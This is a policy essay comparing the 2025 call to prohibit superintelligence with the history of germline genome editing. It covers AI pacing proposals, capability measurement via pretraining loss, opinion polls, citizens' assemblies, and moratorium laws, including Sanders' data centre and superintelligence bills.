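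Donald Trump said in the same debate that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, drew the opposite lesson from Amodei and Altman's testimony. He argued that if even the people building AI said that preventing disaster could not be left to them, governments should believe them.

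### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Two of them are speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pacing the frontier more generally. Looking back on his decision to work in AI, he recalled people asking whether its benefits were worth the risks, as if the chance of disaster were fixed. He thought human choices could change the risk, so the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*".

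He wrote "not just", which keeps the first question open, and he is right that careful developers create less risk than careless ones. But he soon answers the first question himself. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

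This is more candid than the Hong Kong statement, which set out a route to trials without arguing that anyone should take it. Readers can see Amodei's reasons and dispute them. But the promise to stop depends on what Anthropic believes, so the company would again be judging its own compliance. The claim that a pause is infeasible is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his plan. If evaluators could work inside every leading laboratory, and the United States and China could verify each other's promises, a pause would be much more feasible than it is now, and only his arguments that it's undesirable would remain.

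Anthropic made a small practical commitment alongside the essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh also reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but the rise suggests that investors didn't expect the commitment to cost the company much.

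*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is scathing. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop.

Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. The proposed legal wait would add between 360 and 540 days, roughly within Amodei's range. Both figures are generous, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited for permission to use the new one.

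### Measuring the pace

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it, and several people tried to develop one during the autumn. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company published its own figures for all three.

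In November Pachocki proposed "common limits", in a passage that *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length. Developers would promise not to take AI beyond a certain level of ability until their methods for understanding and monitoring it had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow.

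Pachocki suggested measuring ability by the loss from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss is −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ, where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Better predictions give a lower loss. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

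Davidmanheim noticed that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which is a practical problem for a shared limit on loss. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with log probabilities that add up to −12 for each. If one model divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.75. The second looks much closer to a limit of 0.7, although it's no better at predicting. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the example shows how easily a shared limit could treat companies unequally.

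On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) answered by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He also stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan says he aims to avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". This restricts how companies develop AI rather than what kind of system they build, and a company might argue that its own staff provide the oversight.

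Others are trying to define what a pacing rule would restrict. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities, so they need a definition that holds up even when companies relabel their work. They would rather count some harmless research as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it partly because it would leave no computing power for safety research.

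### The 2026 proposals beside the 2025 statement

| | What it restricts | Until when | Who decides | Public consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not specified | Required |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing yet; asks for tools | No end point | US government, with other countries | Not required |
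| Amodei, September | Rate of progress | Models are safe enough and evaluators confirm it | Companies and evaluators, later governments | Not required, but more time for public debate |
| Guterres, September | Pace of development | No end point | Governments, with independent oversight | Not required |
| Amodei, November | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 14 days now, 60 to 90 under the proposed law | Anthropic now, legislators later | Only through elected legislators |
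| Pachocki, November | Going beyond a shared limit | Monitoring reaches a milestone | Developers | Not required |

Pachocki's proposal is the closest in form to the 2025 statement, because it bars developers from passing a limit until they meet a condition. But the condition is technical, developers would set it themselves, and Pachocki expects them to meet it and move on to the next limit. The proposal therefore resembles a translational pathway more than a prohibition.

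None of the 2026 proposals makes public consent a condition. Amodei comes closest in his September essay, where he writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that pacing would allow more time for public deliberation. But a say in how a technology is used gives the public less influence than a say in whether companies build it, and time to deliberate matters little if the decision doesn't depend on the outcome. The 2018 organisers gave the public a similar role when they asked for dialogue alongside the pathway.

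### Does pacing displace prohibition?

The argument that it does starts from the premise that pacing assumes the next model will follow. Officials debating whether a waiting period should last 14 days or 90 have already accepted this. A government that limits the pace of development can also tell worried voters that it has dealt with the problem. And since the companies helped to choose the measures, they may get credit for restraint while working towards the system the 2025 statement would prohibit.

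*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises Amodei's assumption that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy, but complains that he asserts it more than he argues for it. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz considers its idea of the top "woefully inadequate", and the company is racing towards superintelligence at the same time.

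An important difference from 2018, however, is that AI companies were under almost no restraint to begin with. Starting an edited pregnancy was already illegal in most of the countries with the relevant expertise, so a pathway towards trials could only loosen the rules. An AI company that waits 14 days is showing slightly more restraint than it did before. Pacing would displace a prohibition only if one had otherwise been likely, and Kratsios's speech suggests that the US government was no more willing to accept a prohibition than a global speed limit.

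The other reading is that pacing builds what a prohibition would need. A ban on superintelligence requires inspectors inside the laboratories, a common measure of ability across companies, a definition of the forbidden work, and a way for rival countries to check on each other. The 30-word statement supplies none of these, and people are now working on all of them. Embedded evaluators would also help expose work done in secret, as He Jiankui's was, because they would see unreleased models and have a duty to report what they found.

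A person can accept both readings, as Mowshowitz does. He signed the 2025 statement and thinks Anthropic's approach falls far short. Yet *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thanks OpenAI for publishing its loss figures and calls loss a good candidate for one of the measures the field needs. It also quotes a commentator from METR, which evaluates AI models, who considers loss a much better measure than computing power alone because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing. The Future of Life Institute has likewise welcomed the calls for pacing while making further demands.

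The second reading seems better for now, but it depends on who controls the tools. In Amodei's September plan, evaluators verify, report and help to assess, but they can't order a company to stop. Similarly, a measure of ability helps enforce a ban only if somebody outside the company can act on it. The 2020 commission on germline editing designed sensible governance mechanisms, yet three years later the London organisers found that adequate frameworks still weren't in place, so the tools for AI may not appear just because respected people have asked for them.

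### "Not lifted before" and the missing review clause

The 2025 wording is harder to reinterpret than the 2015 wording was. The Hong Kong organisers could point to the 2015 call for regular review, which made their change of direction look like part of the original plan. The Future of Life Institute included no such call, so anyone who wants to replace its conditions with technical milestones has to disagree with the statement openly, as Amodei does when he rejects a pause. "Lifted" also refers to a definite act, because somebody has to repeal a law, usually in public and on a known date, whereas a judgment that something is irresponsible can fade as opinions change.

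This advantage is mostly theoretical until a government enacts the prohibition, because there is nothing to lift before then. The 2015 clause was weaker, but it applied from the day Baltimore read it out, at least to scientists who cared about their colleagues' opinions. The 2025 statement does not constrain AI developers in a comparable way. The debate moved on to pacing within a year, without anyone having to reinterpret the statement.

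The lack of a review clause also has a disadvantage. Review helped to loosen the position on germline editing in 2018, but at the 2023 London summit, part of the same series of reviews, the organisers announced that the requirements were still unmet. Supporters of the 2025 statement have no scheduled occasion for a similar announcement. If companies begin to claim that their monitoring milestones amount to scientific consensus, a scheduled review would be a natural place to contradict them. A legislature could get most of this benefit by requiring a report every year or two on whether the conditions have been met, without letting the reviewers change them.

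## Whose approval counts and how it is measured

Anyone reporting on whether the public has agreed to a technology must first decide which public to ask. The 2015 committee did not assign that task to anyone. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed in *Nature* that each nation should do it for itself. They included Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang.

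### The 2019 moratorium proposal

The group wanted countries to pledge voluntarily not to allow any clinical use of germline editing for a fixed period, and suggested five years. Laboratory research could continue. After that, a country could allow a particular use, but only after taking three steps, which the review *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system* also lists:

1. The government gives public notice of what it wants to allow and discusses it with other countries, for perhaps two years.
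2. It evaluates openly whether the use is justified, on ethical and social grounds as well as scientific and medical ones.
3. It establishes that there is broad societal consensus within the country that the use is appropriate.

National authorities would judge whether consensus existed, as governments already do on other contested questions. Countries could reach different answers, provided each acted openly and took the rest of the world's views seriously. The group did not take consensus to mean either unanimity or a simple majority.

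This gives the 2015 clause a body that can certify consensus, but it narrows "society" from everyone who shares the human genome to the population of one country. There are good reasons to accept this, since no institution can speak for humanity, whereas a government has courts, a parliament and, in a democracy, voters who can remove it if it misjudges their views.

The drawback is that a government hoping to attract clinics would be the one judging whether its public approved. It could rely on a survey as weak as the one He Jiankui pointed to, and the other countries it had consulted could object but not stop it. The judgment would mean even less in a country where people can't safely disagree with the government. Edited people could also move to and have children in countries that had refused to approve the editing.

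In 2019, Jennifer Doudna, who didn't sign the call for a moratorium, worried about one "of indefinite length". The Center for Genetics and Society, in *One Week Later*, was disappointed that the group hadn't asked for a legally binding ban, and called a moratorium "the minimum necessary step". The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *Call for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing*, welcomed a period of international discussion before any country authorised clinical use, but it asked for "broad societal debate", which can end without agreement.

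The US academies' reply is more surprising, because three months earlier their presidents had written of broad scientific consensus. In the National Academies' *Statement on call for moratorium on and international governance framework*, they recognised a need to "achieve broad societal consensus before making any decisions", especially given the global implications. The academies therefore still supported the original condition in 2019, at least on paper, which makes it harder to argue that the condition weakened steadily. The commission they were then setting up later asked for dialogue instead.

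Landon Getz and Graham Dellaire of Dalhousie University defended the 2019 moratorium proposal in The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*. A commenter there objected that its conditions were almost the same as those in the academies' 2017 report, only less rigorous. Getz answered that the moratorium's supporters hadn't decided whether anyone should edit the germline at all, while the 2017 committee had gone on to write rules for doing it. He seems right, because only the 2019 conditions require a country's public to agree.

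Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) would narrow the relevant public further. In *Germline genome editing*, they argue that neither a moratorium nor ordinary law is likely to work, and propose instead an "informed adaptive consensus" among stakeholders, researchers, clinicians and others directly involved in the field. These people are best placed to notice a rogue experiment and shun whoever carried it out. But their careers depend on the technique, so a consensus among them would be poor evidence of what everyone else thinks.

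Getz and Dellaire describe a case in which the public was much easier to identify. The biologist Kevin Esvelt wants to release edited mice on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts. The mice would be immune to the bacterium that causes Lyme disease and so would stop passing it to ticks. Esvelt approached the islanders before he had anything to release, helped them form a steering committee, and has respected their decisions. Nearly everyone affected can take part because the mice would mostly stay on the islands, whereas the effects of germline editing or superintelligence would spread more widely.

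### Who chooses the question

The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, an international network of scholars, thinks earlier public deliberations went wrong before anyone voted or answered a survey. The organising committee of its 2025 summit set out this criticism in a statement led by the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff. *A Reset for Bioethics* (Jasanoff, 2025) calls for "setting aside a science-and-technology first approach", widening the range of questions people deliberate on, and reconsidering who benefits from innovation and who bears its risks.

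The order of questions matters. Suppose officials ask a citizen whether clinics should be allowed to correct the β-thalassaemia gene in embryos, given suitable safeguards. She can say yes or no, but somebody has already chosen the technology. If they first asked what affected families need, she might say better treatment, cheaper embryo testing or help with adoption, and germline editing might come far down the list.

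A public that has listed its needs would have something to compare the clinic's application with, and the 2015 safety condition already required a comparison with alternatives. This is true even if, as a scientist could answer, deliberation needs a specific subject and the public will still have to decide about the application when it arrives.

The 2025 statement also starts from a technology, since its question is when people would accept superintelligence. Some of its signatories would rather start from people's needs. In Hardin's launch release, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and wants controllable tools that help people today. He may be right, but a public that started from its needs could still disagree, particularly if many people wanted cures that narrower tools had failed to deliver.

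### Buy-in, consensus and consent

Consent requires more than buy-in. A surgeon needs the agreement of a particular patient, who has to know what the operation involves and can change her mind until it begins. If she refuses, the operation doesn't happen, however many other people think it's a good idea.

Nobody can apply this rule directly to superintelligence, because one refusal out of eight billion would block it. Democracies face the same problem with taxes and wars, and let a majority or its representatives decide for everyone. They still keep part of the idea of consent, because a known body is entitled to refuse and its refusal has legal effect.

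Consensus protects the minority in another way. According to Baylis, people who disagree must at least be willing to let the decision stand, which gives determined opponents some power.

The 2025 statement's condition of strong public buy-in concerns how supportive people are, but doesn't establish who may refuse. The public as a whole can refuse, since the prohibition stays in place until support is strong. But a large minority can't, and it's unclear whether a single country can. The condition might also be met by support that people give without much information.

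People can also come to accept a technology through habit. Hardly anyone voted for smartphones, but most people would now object if a government took theirs away. AI may be going the same way. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. A company could present that number as buy-in, and it would be some evidence of it, since people choose to use the product.

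So far, using AI hasn't made people comfortable with where it is going. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. A person can like a chatbot and still not want anyone to build a superintelligence. The worry is that people who depend on AI at work may find the next version too hard to refuse.

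### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults alongside its statement. In the poll, 64% wanted superhuman AI to be delayed until it is proven safe or never developed, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

The institute and its supporters read more into these results than the answers support. Hardin described the 64% as wanting to wait for "scientific agreement", though the answer they chose didn't include agreement among scientists. In the same release, Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which seems to be everyone except the 5%. That group would include people who were unsure or who wanted some regulation but had no objection to superintelligence. Zvi took the 64% as agreement with the whole statement, including its public condition.

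Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and added, "We did." The institute had asked only Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity.

In 2026, five other polls measured Americans' views on the pace of AI. Hendrix (2026) collected their wording and results in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

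| Poll, 2026 | Sample | What it asked | "Too fast", or "slow down" plus "stop" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% (43% slow down, 12% stop) |
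| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% (47% slow down, 30% stop) |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% |

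Quinnipiac's total is 22 points higher than CBS's, although the two polls were only about a week apart. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the polls' margins of 3.5 and 2.5 points give a margin on the difference of √(3.5² + 2.5²), or about 4.3 points. Some opinions may have changed that week, when the heads of AI companies warned the UN Security Council about the risks, but the wording probably explains more. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop "until their safety can be evaluated", which someone who eventually wants powerful AI can accept, while CBS's "stop development" option had no end point.

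This is mildly encouraging for the 2025 statement because it suggests that a conditional halt is much more popular than an unconditional one. But the most popular answer in both polls was "slow down", which is closer to pacing development than to prohibiting it. The questions were about powerful AI in general, though, and people might be stricter about superintelligence.

Support also differs by party. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the AP-NORC poll, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If "strong" buy-in means support across parties, a pollster's choice of question could determine whether a poll finds it.

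Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, because he distrusted any single wording. More people were negative than positive about AI in every survey, though the percentages varied a good deal with the wording. In the Pew survey, which offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer.

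Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A scientific consensus that superintelligence is controllable would mainly reassure the second group.

### What polls can and cannot establish

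Polls can more easily show that a condition is unmet than that it is met. When most people in every survey think AI is moving too fast or are more worried than hopeful, it's hard to claim strong buy-in for something far more powerful. I think the public condition clearly isn't currently met, at least in the United States.

The five pace polls don't show that Americans want the policy in the statement, because none included a question about superintelligence or about a ban with two conditions. Today's answers also can't predict what people would say after scientists had declared superintelligence safe, since that announcement is the sort of news that changes minds.

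A poll could properly test the public condition only once there was a specific proposal to approve. It would need to describe the proposed system, who would own it, and what scientists had concluded about the risk, including dissenting views. It would ask how strongly people supported or opposed the plan and whether opponents could accept losing, which is the part of consensus that ordinary polls don't measure. Pollsters would need to repeat it, because enthusiasm on the day of an announcement might not last six months.

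Many people would probably still doubt a government or company that declared the public satisfied. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In AP-NORC's, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, more than trusted either one.

### Three countries

American polls also give a misleading impression of world opinion. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Campaigners for a prohibition usually cite polls of Americans, who are among the more worried. A worldwide poll might support their case less, although people can be excited about AI in general without approving of superintelligence.

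An invented example shows how much the method of counting matters. Countries X, Y and Z hold referendums on whether to allow a superintelligence.

| | Population | Share in favour | People in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 50 million | 70% | 35 million |
| Y | 80 million | 60% | 48 million |
| Z | 400 million | 35% | 140 million |
| Total | 530 million | 42% | 223 million |

The proposal passes by two to one if countries are counted, but fails if people are counted, because only 42% of them support it. It also fails if every country has a veto, whatever the totals are. If only the company's home country counts, the company can build its system in X, or move there from Z.

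The Council of the European Union avoids some of these problems by requiring most decisions to have the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Under that rule, the proposal fails the population test, because X and Y make up two thirds of the countries but less than a quarter of the population. The rule protects a large country from being outvoted by several small ones, but it gives less protection to a small country that refuses. If Z had 5 million people instead of 400 million, with the same 35% in favour, the proposal would pass both tests and Z would have to live with the risk anyway.

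Under the 2019 germline proposal, countries X and Y could each go ahead after consulting country Z. That may be tolerable for germline editing to prevent β-thalassaemia, since Z can still ban the procedure in its own clinics. But Z can't keep out an uncontrolled superintelligence, so if the 2025 statement's public condition is meant to give people a say over risks they will bear, measuring approval separately in each country isn't enough.

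### Citizens' assemblies on genome editing

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen to reflect the population, usually partly by lottery. Its members hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. One argument for assemblies is that polls work poorly on unfamiliar subjects. *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing*, the protocol for a South African project, argues that asking people's opinions on such a technical matter isn't enough unless they can also reason about it together.

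Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues (2022) then reported the project's results in *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing*. They chose a diverse group of 30 people, made sure they knew something about germline editing, and brought them together by video call on three consecutive weekday evenings. Facilitators encouraged the group to look for consensus. An overwhelming majority would allow germline editing, if it was safe and effective, to prevent genetic disease and to give children immunity to tuberculosis and HIV. Significant majorities opposed enhancement. Participants cared most about how serious a condition was, and they wanted equal access.

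These answers are more useful than a single percentage because the group distinguished between uses, as the 2015 clause asked society to do, and gave reasons. The group also accepted the purpose of He Jiankui's experiment but not his methods, which were unsafe.

Thirty people can't show what a country of about 60 million thinks. Even if the researchers had drawn the group at random, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points, compared with about 3 for an ordinary national poll. The researchers also noted that the results agreed with policy principles that Thaldar and others had already proposed. It would be better if people with no published position ran the meetings on a question this contested, though the agreement doesn't mean the researchers steered the group.

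The choice of participants can affect a consultation's result as much as the evidence they hear. In September 2022 a British citizens' jury, made up entirely of people with personal experience of genetic conditions, met near Cambridge to consider whether the government should look at changing the law on editing embryos to prevent serious genetic conditions. Seventeen of the 21 jurors voted in favour and four against. There is a good argument for asking these people first, since they know what the diseases are like, and many people with disabilities have complained that others decide for them. But the jury did not represent British society as a whole, because it left out nearly everyone else, including taxpayers who would fund the treatment and people who object to it on religious grounds.

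Australian researchers held a similar jury, which, according to *Malleable Morality*, led to a campaign for a global citizens' assembly on genome editing. *Malleable Morality* also quotes the bioethicist Alessandro Blasimme, who argues that people must be able to challenge an earlier consensus at any time. An assembly that reports only once can't provide this, so a government would have to convene a new one every few years, or whenever the evidence changed.

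### An assembly to set the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. They published it in September, eleven days after Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing.

Landemore and Tang start from the stag hunt, a problem in game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, leaving the others with nothing. All would prefer the stag, but each will stay only if he trusts the rest. In their version, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country gains by racing.

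Trust can decide whether hunters cooperate, even when their preferences don't change. In an invented example, a share of the stag is worth 10 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, so a hunter should stay if the chance that everyone else stays is above 30%. With five other hunters, each 75% likely to stay, that chance is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so he should go after the hare. If each is 90% likely to stay, the chance rises to 59% and he should wait for the stag.

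Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. They point out that evaluators the companies chose, applying risk thresholds the companies wrote, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The assembly would be the independent witness.

This depends on everyone preferring the stag. Donald Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins," a remark quoted by Hendrix. It suggests that some players would rather lead even if they were sure others would wait. For them the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A trusted witness could confirm that the other side had slowed down, but that would not give them a reason to slow down too.

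An assembly also may not be the right witness. Ordinary citizens can't tell whether a laboratory is secretly training a stronger model. They would depend on inspectors, so governments might as well listen to the inspectors directly. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* gives assemblies the more suitable job of deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept to get it. Members can do this slowly, without diagnosing a technical emergency.

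An assembly could fill a gap in the 2025 statement by setting a limit on the acceptable risk that a superintelligence escapes control. Scientists can estimate that risk, but they can't determine from their expertise alone whether 1% is acceptable. Once the assembly had set the limit, scientists could say whether a proposed system met it. This would make the scientific condition clearer and let the public influence it before any company had a finished product to sell.

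Landemore's earlier article, from August, is more specific about how to consult the whole world. She proposes three stages:

1. AI companies use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, if anything, and what it should never be allowed to do. This could produce a draft within months, with results separated by region where people disagree.
2. Participants discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
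3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the draft.

The words "if anything" partly answer the Observatory's complaint, because they let people say that they don't want the technology. Parts of the plan have also been tried. Landemore cites a 2022 exercise in which Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality.

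The first stage worries me most. The companies that need the public's approval would collect and summarise its opinions. That is a conflict of interest, much as it would have been for He Jiankui to survey the public about editing embryos. Landemore acknowledges some of this. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries compared, and she accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. The draft would also leave out people who don't use chatbots, who may well be the people who like AI least. She argues that time is short and that later stages can correct the draft. But early drafts tend to last, because anyone who wants a change has to argue for it.

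Some political scientists doubt the whole approach of random selection and deliberation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on these methods, and should look instead at enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Such publics, which include trade unions, churches and political parties, are less representative than a group chosen by lottery, but they last beyond a single meeting and can punish a government that ignores them.

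Ireland combined a citizens' assembly with a referendum when it reconsidered its abortion ban. Before the 2018 referendum, an assembly of 99 citizens met over several weekends, and 64% of those who voted supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. Politicians and campaigners argued about the recommendations, and then 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The questions differed, so the similar percentages are partly luck. But the assembly clarified the choice before the whole electorate voted on it, which is about as close to collective consent as a country is likely to get.

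No such electorate exists for the world. Landemore hopes the UN will convene the final assembly, and she compares the document it would produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments find embarrassing to violate. She also expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. That might persuade most governments, but it's a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design the chips and run the leading laboratories.

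## What becomes of the conditions when they are written into law

Polls and assemblies can show what people think about a technology, but only a law can stop someone who wants to go ahead anyway. The main laws on germline editing do not include a test of consensus, and neither do the AI bills of 2026, although one of them quotes the 2025 statement.

### Gene editing laws

The American ban on germline trials dates from December 2015 and is a short provision in the annual law that funds the FDA. Normally, a company that wants to test a new treatment on people applies to the agency and may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless it objects. The provision forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging an application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic change. The law treats such an application as not received, so the 30 days never start. The ban applies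 without anyone having to show that the edit is dangerous or that the public opposes it.

The provision expires with each funding law, but Congress has kept renewing it. A House subcommittee left it out in May 2019, but the full committee restored it less than two weeks later. The full-year funding law of November 2025 ran to the end of September 2026, and the stopgap laws that Congress passes when it misses a deadline normally continue the old terms. House members had drafted the original provision by June 2015, six months before the Washington summit, so they can't have taken the idea from the 2015 clause.

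Since 1997, Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention has allowed changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. About 30 countries have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany have not, but they have their own bans. A Council of Europe committee re-examined the article after CRISPR arrived and in 2022 left it unchanged, apart from clarifying some terms. The convention also requires governments to ensure public discussion of the fundamental questions raised by biology and medicine. But the ban doesn't depend on the outcome of that discussion, and member countries would have to amend the treaty to lift it.

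People disagree about whether South Africa bans heritable gene editing. The 2024 research guidelines list requirements for it, including a scientific and medical justification, informed consent and long-term monitoring, which implies that editing could be allowed if it met them. Critics reply that the National Health Act already makes such editing a crime, because it prohibits manipulating genetic material, including that of embryos, "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". On a narrow reading, that covers only copying a person. But the Act defines reproductive cloning as manipulating genetic material to achieve the reproduction of a human being, which could describe editing an embryo and transferring it to a womb. Guidelines can't override a statute, so a court would have to decide, and neither reading depends on whether South Africans agree with editing.

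Baylis and three colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020. They found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it.

Restraint therefore seems to have depended more on these laws than on the 2015 clause, though the two are hard to separate because most countries with capable laboratories had both. The closest test of the norm alone was in China in 2018, where the guidelines weren't legally binding, and the norm failed. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Russia is better evidence for the norm. In 2019 the Moscow geneticist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for deaf couples. Russian law was unclear, but the health ministry called clinical use premature, and Rebrikov said he would not proceed without official approval.

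A ban with no conditions for lifting it has a practical advantage, because nobody can claim to have met them. He Jiankui could argue that he had satisfied the academies' criteria, but he could not have made that argument under the American budget provision, which has no criteria. However, such a ban also stays in place regardless of new evidence. If germline editing became safe and most Americans wanted it, a couple with β-thalassaemia could still only lobby Congress to change the law.

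### The bill that quotes the 2025 statement

The 2025 statement reached the US Senate within six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) quoted both of the statement's conditions in its findings, the opening part of the bill. Findings explain why Congress should pass a bill but don't oblige anyone to do anything. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the official version, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee.

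The binding part of the bill would bar anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. The term would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site that could draw more than 20 megawatts and had the liquid cooling or densely powered racks that AI chips need.

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws with a long list of effects:

- The federal government approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
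- Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs.
- Communities that a data centre would affect can approve or reject it.

One of those laws must also expressly terminate the moratorium. *Section by Section*, the sponsors' guide to the bill, states that the moratorium "shall not be lifted" until one does, which echoes the wording of the 2025 statement.

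The bill's list includes neither of the 2025 statement's conditions. Officials would decide whether AI products are safe, without needing broad agreement among scientists, and the bill doesn't require public support for superintelligence. It does give local people a veto, which is closer to consent than anything in the 2025 statement, but the veto covers only data centres near them. If a town refused a data centre, the company could still train a superintelligence somewhere else.

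The requirement of express termination is the best-drafted part. A company's claim to have met every requirement would have no legal effect, because only Congress can end the restriction and it has to do so in plain words. The list of required effects is weaker than it looks, because one Congress can't bind the next. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without protecting jobs or electricity bills.

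If Congress does nothing, the gene editing provision's ban on germline trials lapses, but a data centre moratorium would continue.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders returned in September with S. 5493, a bill he proposed with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

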